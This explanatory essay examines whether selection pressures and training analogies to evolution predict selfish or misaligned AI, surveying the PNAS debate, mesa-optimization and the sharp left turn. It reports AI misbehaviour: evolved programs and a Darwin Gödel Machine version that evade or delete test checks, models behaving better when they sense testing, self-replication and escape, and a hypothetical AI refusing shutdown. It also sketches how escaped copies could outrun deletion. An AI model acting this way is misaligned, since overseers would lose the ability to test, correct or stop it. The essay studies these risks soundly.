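Many harmless things meet Lewontin's conditions. Jokes vary, people repeat them more or less accurately, and the funnier ones spread. Browsers meet the conditions too, and Hendrycks doesn't suggest that they are dangerous. He argues that Darwinian selection becomes worrying when it acts on agents, which can adapt their behaviour and affect the world directly. This explains why selection among AI agents could do more harm than selection among browsers, but it doesn't show that selection among AI agents is strong or favours harmful traits.

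The strength of selection depends first on how much copying rates differ. If assistants A, B and C left 0.95, 1 and 1.05 copies instead of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, one generation would raise average flattery only from 30% to 30.7%. Small differences add up over generations, so the speed of copying also matters. At these rates, C would take 23 generations to become ten times as common as A. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. At that pace, 23 generations would take between four and five years, compared with 14 minutes at 100 generations an hour.

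Hendrycks expects something closer to the second figure, because an AI could change its own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But a code change counts as a generation only once something makes the better version spread, such as customers noticing that it saves them money, and that usually takes weeks or months. Very fast selection is more plausible where a computer can automatically score thousands of variants and keep the best.

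Luck also matters more in a small population. Under a standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a single new variant with a reproductive advantage *s* in a population of *N* individuals eventually replaces all the others with a probability of about

(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

In a population of 1,000, a variant with a 5% advantage has a 9.5% chance of taking over, compared with 0.1% for a variant with no advantage. In a population of ten, the chances are 15% and 10%, so the advantage makes much less difference. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so which designs survive may depend more on individual decisions, lawsuits and luck than on steady selection. Selection could act much more efficiently on a population of millions of cheap agents that copied one another's methods. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warnings about evolvable AI are therefore more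 worrying for such agents than for the few large models that companies release and retire one at a time.

The direction of selection depends on what people notice and who bears the harm. An assistant that deletes its owner's files will lose customers, so competition selects against that fault even without regulation. Competition is less likely to remove flattery, because many users enjoy it, and a confident false answer can sell as well as a true one if the customer can't check it. Competition gives the least protection when the harm falls on somebody else. A firm would quickly drop an AI that cheated it, but might well keep one that cheated its suppliers. Fines can change this if someone detects the cheating often enough for the expected fine to exceed the profit.

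## Are AI systems more like domesticated animals than wild competitors?

So far, people have done nearly all the choosing among AI systems, by buying, copying and retiring them. Hendrycks treats this as a minor point, because Lewontin's conditions can hold whoever does the choosing. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that who chooses strongly affects which traits evolve. Wolves and sheepdogs both descend from animals that varied, resembled their parents and bred at different rates, but sheepdogs obey commands because shepherds chose which dogs to breed.

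Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept this as a remark about definitions, but they object that he then predicts selfish machines from what happens among wild animals, where nobody chooses which ones breed.

### Darwinian spaces

To describe the difference, Boudry and Friederich borrow an idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued in 2009 that a population can be more or less Darwinian. He rates populations on several scales, such as how accurately their members copy themselves, and treats the ratings as coordinates in a "Darwinian space". Most animals are close together in this space. Empires are far from them, because successful empires grow but do not clearly have offspring. The table roughly places AI development on five scales that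 Boudry and Friederich discuss.

| Scale | Typical wild animals | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | mostly changes that engineers choose |
| Fidelity of copying | very high but imperfect | near perfect for a copied model, much lower between a model and its successor |
| Size of steps | mostly small | small updates and occasional redesigns |
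| Transfer across lineages | rare | constant |
| Direction by foresighted designers | none | strong |

Selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. When a cell copies its DNA, it initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but proofreading and repair generally reduce the error rate in animals and plants to no more than one in ten billion. The remaining errors supply new variants. A computer normally copies a model's parameters without errors, so an escaped model that merely duplicated itself could spread widely without getting any better at spreading. Most computer viruses spread this way, which is why Boudry and Friederich call them a marginal case of natural selection.

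The transfer of traits between AI lineages is less reassuring than some suggest. They argue that selection weakens when companies constantly borrow each other's improvements, because the lines of descent become tangled. Yet bacteria swap genes all the time, and this is one of the main ways drug resistance spreads. An article in Stuff describes how a language model might do something similar on purpose, by predicting which abilities it needs to replicate and then finding and adding the code.

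Boudry and Friederich give most weight to direction by designers. Designers can direct which variants appear, which survive, or both, and choosing the survivors has the larger effect. Plant breeders sometimes irradiate seeds to cause random mutations, but the resulting crops still suit farmers because the breeders discard the plants that don't.

### Breeding for docility

One definition of domestication is human control of reproduction. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* finds this criterion already in use in the nineteenth century. House cats only partly qualify, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems qualify easily. OpenAI's staff decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

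On this view, fierce competition need not produce aggressive machines. Dog breeders compete for customers, and few families will buy from a breeder whose dogs bite, so more competition would eliminate biting faster. In the Price equation, competition can increase the size of the covariance between a trait and copying, but customers determine its sign. Some customers want vicious dogs, and armies will want lethal machines, so Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe.

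Their industrial examples are aviation and nuclear power. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, because passengers care about safety, investigators study every accident and regulators enforce standards. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

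AI differs from aircraft and nuclear reactors, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. A reactor can fail in a limited number of ways that engineers have studied, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways nobody has thought of, and its makers understand little of its inner workings. Boudry and Friederich answer that these differences make AI harder to regulate but don't give selfish systems an advantage. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks. However, regulators could ground an unsafe aircraft or close an unsafe reactor, so the two industries are evidence about regulated competition, and AI companies have so far faced much less regulation.

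An intelligent system might also work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich suspect this argument is circular, since a system would already need to be somewhat selfish to want to deceive its breeders. For natural selection to be the cause, the deceit would also have to build up over many generations without the developers managing to select against it.

They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human control. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would be less Darwinian but little comfort to people, because the AIs would control the breeding.

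### The Russian foxes

The best-known test of breeding for docility began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started selecting silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk. He and Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work after his death, began with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Each month an experimenter offered every pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team scored the foxes at maturity and bred only the tamest, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would be inherited rather than learned.

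By the sixth generation, the team needed a new top class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Trut reported in 1999 that this class contained 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after about 40 years. Some foxes also had floppy ears, white patches or curly tails, although nobody had selected for these traits. In a separate line, the institute successfully bred foxes for aggression towards people.

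In 2019 Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues pointed out that the founding foxes came from farmed stock, not the wild. Their ancestors lived on fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs taken there in the 1920s show friendly foxes with white patches, so Lord's team doubted that selection for tameness had created the physical changes. Trut and two colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes were "a far cry" from theirs. The dispute is mainly about ears and coats, and does not challenge the central result that selection made the foxes tamer. But because the founders' ancestors had already spent decades in cages, the experiment doesn't show how quickly people could tame a wild species.

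Belyaev's unusual starting population matters less to the comparison with AI, which has never been wild, than his other advantages do. He wanted tameness above all, whereas AI companies also want ability and low costs. His fox pups also did not know that being offered food by hand was a test, while some AI models have behaved better when they wrote that they were probably being tested.

### When selection escapes the breeder

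Hens are a hard case for Boudry and Friederich, because breeding can favour selfish hens even though people control their reproduction completely. A breeder who keeps several hens to a cage and picks the best layers may be picking bullies, which lay more eggs by driving their neighbours from the food. Caged hens can also peck each other to death. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, instead kept or rejected whole families of hens according to how the group did. In results published in 1996, annual deaths fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations, and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237. Breeders had been favouring selfishness by measuring each hen's laying, and measuring the group's performance removed much of it. A company could make the same mistake by scoring AI agents separately when they share a task.

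Breeders can also miss a trait they aren't looking for. In 1967 American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but contained enough of a natural poison to make people sick. The government withdrew it three years later. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention poisonous potatoes as an example of what can happen when breeders don't understand the underlying biology.

Drug resistance is different because nobody breeds the bacteria, and doctors only try to kill them. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, of which 1,000 are resistant, and a course of treatment kills 99.99% of the ordinary ones but only half of the resistant ones. About 100,000 ordinary bacteria and 500 resistant ones survive, so the resistant share rises from one in a million to about one in 200. If the survivors multiply back to a billion and the patient takes the same drug again, about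 96% of the bacteria left will be resistant. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948.

Computer programs have similarly evolved ways around their experimenters' controls. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk, but some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over.

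In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and stop copying there. When he made the inputs match those of the main environment, the organisms evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and copied faster afterwards.

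Ofria's organisms weaken the charge of circularity. They had no wish to deceive him and no idea that he existed, yet deception spread because the test removed the organisms that failed to deceive. AI developers who delete every model they catch misbehaving could produce a similar effect if models that misbehave undetected leave descendants. But the comparison is limited because Ofria's organisms copied themselves and he only removed some of them, whereas AI developers also decide which systems to copy and can change the test between generations.

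### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish between "breeder" conditions, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" conditions, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. But they are much more worried than Boudry and Friederich, because they think current methods are moving towards ecosystem conditions.

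Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, shows on a small scale what people fear could happen if AI systems evolve like wild competitors. Ray put a self-copying program of 80 instructions into a simulated computer with limited memory and occasional random errors. Nobody scored the programs, so those that copied themselves most became common. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Some host programs then evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved to get around it.

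The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is closer to modern AI. It uses a language model to rewrite the code of a programming agent, tests the new version on programming tasks, and stores successful versions as possible parents. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry reports that Müller and colleagues see this as edging towards an ecosystem. He replies that people still chose the tests that determine which agents have descendants. He is right that people were in charge, but the breeding still went wrong at one point. When Zhang's team tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used their tools, one version scored well by removing the markers that the team used to detect false reports. The researchers caught this because they could inspect the version's whole line of descent.

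Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with domestication partly because farmers select animals for traits such as fur and milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, while developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control animals. Boudry answers that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability without making them harder to control. But chess programs only choose chess moves, and one that could also send emails and rent servers would be a better test.

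They also argue that nobody centrally controls AI models whose parameters anyone can download. Even if a company selects for docility, users may later select for models that evade filters or keep people's attention. Boudry compares this to dog breeding, in which thousands of people with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. He says an AI bred for crime would be the work of criminals, not blind evolution. That distinction helps decide who is to blame, but it matters less to the victims, because a system bred to evade filters will be good at evading them whatever its breeder intended.

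PNAS published Boudry's condensed version of these arguments on 2 July as *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. He had made a similar case in a Quillette essay in May 2026, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered the same day in *Reply to Boudry*. They argued that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and may never see its rarest failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, ten thousand tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand disasters. They also cited preprints by X. Pan et al. (2025) and A. Air et al. (2026), which reported that AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting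 and had made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They conceded that none of this resulted from evolution, but thought it could make an ecosystem possible.

Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they wanted regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that caution can also cause deaths, citing European countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots although COVID caused far more of them. On testing, he replied that dog breeders also relied on outward behaviour alone for millennia. This is true, but a breeder's mistake affected one litter at a time, while a company may release the same model to millions of people at once.

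The two sides are closer on policy than on predictions. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works, the authors call for "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, had similarly proposed that robots reproduce only in special centres with a switch to halt the process. Boudry thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, but he expects a long contest like the one with computer viruses, with well-behaved AIs hunting down feral ones. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

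### From breeder to ecosystem

A system does not have to escape dramatically to leave the breeder's control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS eight days after Boudry's, suggest checking for five properties:

- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
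- It can produce variation, for example by rewriting its own code.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a market, an automatic score or success at evading controls.
- It can act on the outside world through a browser, a cloud service or a robot.

Some AI agents already keep memories, write tools and use browsers, so the first property is probably the most important to restrict. Rana and Singh would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to record each system's ancestry. People could use these records to help detect when a fault had started to spread from one version to the next.

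An escaped system could establish itself only if each copy made more than one new copy, on average, before defenders deleted it. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days on average, and defenders find and delete 8% of copies each day. A copy then lasts 12.5 days on average and makes 1.25 new ones, so the population grows. If defenders raise the daily rate to 12%, each copy makes only about 0.83, and the population dies out. A variant that avoided half of those deletions would make about 1.67, and its population would grow. Defenders therefore have the best chance while there are few copies and little variation among them.

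The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were more like escaped animals than a feral population. They had escaped their handlers, but an escaped animal founds a feral population only if it breeds, and most of the agents leading the attack stopped when their runs ended. A reader of Boudry's essay argued, however, that they had already erased the boundary between domesticated and feral.

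Companies could also give up control without any AI escaping, by letting agents start other agents and keeping those that earn the most. People would still own the computers and could in theory turn everything off. But if nobody examined the new agents before the next generation replaced them, selection would be nearly as blind as in Tierra.

### Becoming one evolutionary unit

Both sides in PNAS assume that humans and AI will remain separate. Szathmáry is known for his work on major evolutionary transitions, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger individual that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells became animals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight major transitions in nearly 4 billion years. Szathmáry fears another, in which AI replaces or dominates humans, but *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*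 (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) suggests that the two might instead merge into a single unit of selection. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls the idea speculative.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that humans and AI could merge without brain chips if children received AI devices carrying algorithms copied from their parents' devices. Each child would then inherit both genes and an AI, and selection could favour human-AI pairs that worked well together.

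Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways humans and AI might become bound together, each giving control of reproduction to somebody different. In the first, a lasting AI system that does not reproduce influences which people succeed. If institutions allowed people to have children only in partnership with that system, whoever ran it would have great power over human reproduction. In the second, AI systems reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, as separate species do, so each side would need ways to punish or abandon a partner that cheated. In the third, children inherit AIs from their parents, and whoever made the rules of inheritance, perhaps a government or the company that supplied the devices, would have control.

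Rainey also describes a biological case that is closer to the successor argument than the gorilla story, because the superior competitor came from within the species. Tasmanian devils suffer from a contagious cancer that began as one animal's own cells and now spreads from devil to devil as a separate evolving lineage. Rainey adds that such a lineage need not remain an enemy, because in experiments with microbes, cells that exploited their group could become the group's means of reproducing.

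A merger would not guarantee humans an equal position. The ancestors of our cells formed when one microbe took in another, which became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies energy. Mitochondria survive in almost every cell of our bodies, but they have lost most of their genes and are largely controlled by the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could become similarly essential but subordinate, even though they made the AI. Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that an evolutionary individual would not necessarily have a single mind, so people might keep separate thoughts while losing control over reproduction.

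Inheritance within families looks too slow for this to happen soon. Human generations last about 25 years, while companies update their AI models at least yearly. If each yearly update replaced a fifth of what a family's AI had inherited, less than 0.5% would remain after 25 years. Selection could hardly act on family traits that disappeared so fast.

Rainey's example of businesses avoids this difficulty. A company could store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI system, copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the kinds of business that produced the most successful copies. Rainey expects such businesses to hire and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. The owners would control this reproduction at first, but they could also let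 the AI decide whether to open new branches.

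## Does human evolution predict that trained systems will miss their makers' aims?

A dog breeder can produce gentle dogs by choosing gentle puppies, without knowing what in a dog's brain makes it gentle. AI companies also select for behaviour they can observe, but the successor argument's fourth premise says that this will not reliably give their machines the aims the companies want. Its defenders often point to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left the most descendants, yet few people today try to leave as many as they can, and hundreds of millions use contraception. Companies that train an AI to be helpful may likewise end up with one that cares about something else.

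### Red doors and blue doors

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave this comparison its technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible options for those that score well by a measure stored inside it. A program that compares chess moves fits this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but its designer did the searching, so it is not an optimiser. Training is also a search, through possible values of a network's parameters, guided by a measure called the base objective. This search may find a network that itself compares plans and picks the best. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and call the measure it uses its mesa-objective.

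Engineers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors scores as well as one that heads for red things. In a new maze with a blue door and some other red object, the agent that heads for red things would navigate just as skilfully but go past the door to reach the red object.

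More training in the same mazes would not fix the agent's aim. Training changes parameters only when a different setting would have scored better, and in a thousand mazes with red doors, an agent that aims for doors scores no better than one that aims for red things. If ten of the mazes had a blue door and a red vase, the agent that aims for red things would lose ten points, and training would begin to correct it. Engineers can therefore remove a mistaken aim only if their training examples include cases where it lowers the score.

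Hubinger and colleagues call this the inner alignment problem, because the engineers chose a good objective and the network learned a different one. Engineers can also choose a bad objective, for instance by rewarding the agent for reaching any door when they wanted it to leave the building. That is a failure of outer alignment, and even a network that learned the objective perfectly would do the wrong thing.

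Hubinger and colleagues used human evolution as an illustration. In their analogy, natural selection is the training process and inclusive fitness is the base objective, but selection produced brains that plan for other ends, such as a comfortable life without children. In a footnote, they said they did not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and called it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

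### Squirrels and sugar

Yudkowsky and Soares put much more weight on it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It*. On the book's website, they explain why selection tends to produce creatures that want proxies for success, meaning things that usually go along with it, instead of success itself. A squirrel that buried nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels had to survive many winters before any animal could understand all that, and an urge to bury nuts could evolve far more easily.

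Such urges work crudely. In a few studies, squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent. Our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, so they evolved a liking for sweetness. Sweetness was a good guide to food when the sweetest things around were fruit and honey, but became a bad one once people could make soft drinks.

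Yudkowsky and Soares see the same ambiguity in AI training. A model could earn high ratings from users because it aims to help them or because it aims to get high ratings. They think current models are learning to aim at the ratings, which would explain episodes like GPT-4o's flattery in 2025.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals for humans to miss. The analogy between evolution and training can still hold, because it needs only a process that keeps whatever scores well. But the objection matters when people count successes and failures. A company can compare what it wanted from a model with what it got, but evolution has no aim to compare results with, so whether inventions like condoms make humans a failure depends on the measure a writer picks.

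### The sharp left turn

The analogy so far suggests that AI systems might acquire the wrong aims. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, added a prediction about when people would notice. He expects that at some point an AI will start to master subjects far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behaviour will then turn out to have been shallow.

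He again argues from human history. People reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, so human abilities carried over to problems they had not evolved to solve. The behaviour that had served reproduction did not carry over in the same way. Once people could reason about their genes, they still ate and had sex for pleasure rather than for their genes' sake, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

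Soares gives a reason to expect abilities to carry over further than aims. An AI can learn the same lessons about how to think from many different tasks. If it misjudges the strength of steel, its bridges will fall down whatever it wanted them for, and correcting the mistake will help it with everything else made of steel. But nothing in the physical world corrects an AI for wanting the wrong bridge, so it can get better at reasoning while aiming at almost anything. Better reasoning may even weaken the restraints its makers trained into it, since a more capable agent is more likely to notice that staying switched on would help it (the instrumental convergence argument again).

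He imagines a company called OpenMind whose systems follow instructions, let their operators remove them from video games, don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then its system makes the turn, and it still applies what it learned about clear thinking but stops accepting shutdown.

OpenMind's evidence looks just like the evidence a company with safe systems would have. Soares admits this is inconvenient, because people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. Such a prediction can still be true, but readers have to judge it by its mechanism rather than its record. Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

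The mechanism can also support the opposite conclusion, that aims carry over further than abilities. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes this optimistic case in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), a review of the debate. The optimists argue that it is usually much easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he opposes making one. If training can give an AI preferences like that at all, they will cover many things that neither the AI nor anyone else can yet do. Byrnes replies that everything depends on how firmly the AI holds the preference, and whether it would survive years of discovering new ideas and options.

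### What a genome can specify

Byrnes had already argued that evolution is the wrong thing to compare with AI training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he pointed out that natural selection designed the brain's way of learning from scratch, whereas engineers design their learning algorithms themselves. He prefers to line the two up like this:

| In humans | In an AI system |
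|---|---|
| the genome | the code that engineers write for building and training it |
| learning during a lifetime | training |
| how an adult thinks and acts | how the trained model behaves |

Evolution does not appear in the table, because engineers have taken its place.

Pope (2023) concludes from this, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, that contraception and ice cream do not illustrate the worry about AI, which is that a single trained network will meet a new situation and act on aims its makers did not know it had. Each human brain starts learning afresh at birth, from rewards such as sweetness and pain, in whatever surroundings it finds. Somebody who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. Ancient and modern humans are therefore like two separate training runs on different data, although people often describe humans as if evolution had trained them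 on the African savannah and then released them into modern cities.

The genome is too small for evolution to have dictated much about the brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds about 6 billion bits. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so even if every letter described the brain, the genome would have one bit for roughly every 17,000 connections. It can set up a brain that learns and has some likes and dislikes, but it can't specify what the brain will conclude. Evolution also couldn't easily have given people a desire for inclusive fitness, because nobody had that concept until the twentieth century and there was nothing in the brain to attach the desire to.

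AI training adjusts every parameter directly, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about honesty and kindness before their makers start to reward either. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggests this is a reason for hope, because aims built on concepts should carry over to new situations better than aims built on sensations such as sweetness.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference and argue that it makes the problem worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on their book's website, they reason that a small genome had to use simple solutions. It had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so it sometimes produced people who really care about honesty. Training can store vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so a model has less need to be honest in order to sound honest. They add that a model can learn to imitate friendliness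 without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

This is a reasonable warning about mistaking imitation for character, but it also weakens the original analogy. If the results of selection depend so heavily on the size of the genome and the lives of early humans, then the human case is poor evidence about what a very different process will produce. The remaining argument, that a great many possible aims would fit the training data, does not depend on evolution.

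### What culture did

Pope also has an explanation of humanity's sudden rise that would not apply to AI. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, so lasting progress depends on slow genetic change. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself only twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years, compared with one round of selection. If each generation passed on just a ten-thousandth of what it learned, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. In Pope's account, human brains were already learning at this speed, and the sudden rise began when people started passing on what they learned.

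AI developers can't make a similar gain by preserving learning that used to be lost, because they already train models on an enormous amount of what humanity has written. They do train each new model largely from scratch, but reusing the work put into older ones would help little. If each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before it, all the previous models together used only about 11% as much as the newest. Pope therefore thinks that evolution gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn. He compares evolution to a carmaker run by lunatics who used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers would learn nothing about fuel tanks from the explosions of those cars.

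*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls it quite a leap for Pope to explain a single episode and then ask people to stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress, since that standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope has the stronger argument, because a past case supports a forecast only if its causes are likely to recur. But he needs to be right about the cause, and passing on knowledge cannot be the whole difference between humans and other animals, because chimpanzees also learn skills from their mothers.

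Byrnes argues that two other human abilities mattered as much: judging which ideas make sense, and building new ideas on the ones they keep. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available models could not do this in a lasting way, because what they worked out in one conversation did not change what they knew in the next. Some agents now keep memories between sessions, which is a step in that direction. He expects that a system with all these abilities would keep creating new options for itself, as humans did, and that its makers could not have tested its aims against options nobody had thought of.

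Pope agrees that progress could become very fast if AIs did AI research or collected their own training data. He expects most alignment methods to keep working through such changes, because methods designed for one generation of models have usually worked on the next with some adjustment. He proposes testing this by applying a method for making models safer together with one for making them more capable, and measuring whether the gain in ability weakens the safety method.

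### If evolution had kept watch

Byrnes rejects the evolutionary analogy and offers a story in its place. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them pain so that they avoid injury, and a taste for sugar so that they eat well. She tests her design in the Africa of the time, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are drinking cola, exploring imaginary worlds on a screen, and taking drugs to suppress the appetites she gave them. Her creations have surprised her even though she, unlike natural selection, designed them with a goal in mind. Byrnes therefore keeps much of the worry that trained systems will miss their makers' aims, though he grants that a more careful designer could have predicted some of the surprises.

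Ev also did not check in for 100,000 years, a mistake that AI companies need not repeat. Evolution likewise does not intervene when a teenager is learning habits that will leave him childless. Pope says that a developer who wanted to reproduce evolution's failure would have to build a learner whose rewards made no reference to human aims, give it about a billion times as much optimising power as the process meant to guide it, and let it run unsupervised. No sensible company would do this, even if it cared only about how capable the system was.

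Another reader of Byrnes's essay points out that companies give their models a far more detailed description of what people want than anything Ev gave humans. Byrnes answers that no current model has yet made the turn he worries about, so their good behaviour can't settle what will happen afterwards. He also doubts that close supervision can last, because an AI that ran a company would have to keep working things out in areas its supervisors had not foreseen and might not understand.

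Retraining gives a model's makers an advantage over evolution, but it corrects only the faults that somebody can detect. Suppose a new model has 100 faults in its aims, and its makers' tests can reveal 90 of them. If each round of retraining removes half of the remaining detectable faults, ten rounds will remove nearly all 90. The model will then pass every test but still have the ten faults that the tests can't reveal.

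Several responses to the 2025 book focus on this point. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* answers the chapter in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, and argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals. Breeding is a better comparison because, as in training, someone is choosing with a purpose. This makes the outlook less bleak but not safe, since breeders have accidentally produced bullying hens and poisonous potatoes.

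Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, complained that its case relies on a sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly argue for. If AI improves gradually, its makers can find and fix mistaken aims in systems too weak to do much harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even an AI with strange motives could follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, just as a taxi driver who cares only about the fare will still take his passengers to the airport. Engineers would then not need to reproduce human values in full. But the situations that matter most are those in which an AI could seize power, and engineers can't safely test how an AI behaves when it really has that chance.

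### Eight billion people and the pill

The sharpest dispute is over whether human evolution is an example of failure at all. The figures themselves are not controversial. More than 8 billion people are alive. According to the United Nations, women had an average of about five children in the 1960s and have a little over two now. A population needs about 2.1 to hold steady, and more than half of all countries are below that level. South Korea's rate in 2024 was about 0.75. At that rate, each generation is about 36% as large as the one before, and 100 people would have about 13 grandchildren between them.

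Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, points to the 8 billion people now alive, which he says is more than 10,000 times the population of a typical great ape species. He argues that this is the result that counts, whatever individuals think they are doing, and compares Soares to an engineer who criticises a detail of a design and ignores its score. He doesn't think contraception undermines his argument, since people have had something like condoms for at least 5,000 years. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by extinct intelligent species, and we don't.

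The absence of ruins he points to is weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, humans are the only species on Earth to have built a technological civilisation, so we have only one case to judge from, and it isn't over.

One of his readers objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations, and that it can even drive a population extinct. Most people do little to make their own genes more common in this sense. Byrnes remarks that if people wanted to spread their genes, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks readers whether they would agree to die now if something devoted entirely to spreading their genes took their place.

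Cannell replies that humans are a success by any reasonable measure, and that selection will correct a shortage of children if one develops. The correction could be quick. Suppose half the couples in a population strongly want children and have three each, the other half have one each, and children always inherit their parents' level of desire. The share of people with the strong desire would rise from 50% to 75% in one generation, then to 90% and 96% in the next two. Real families are much less predictable, so the change would take longer, but it would go in the same direction.

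Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *A lot of people want kids*, another page on the book's website. They accept that people love their children, but say that people don't care about the genes in them. In their view, whenever technology has let humans have more of what they enjoy while spreading their genes less, humans have used it. They expect that many parents would replace their children's DNA with something else if that gave the children longer and healthier lives. Natural selection could not correct this, because those children would have no genes for it to act on.

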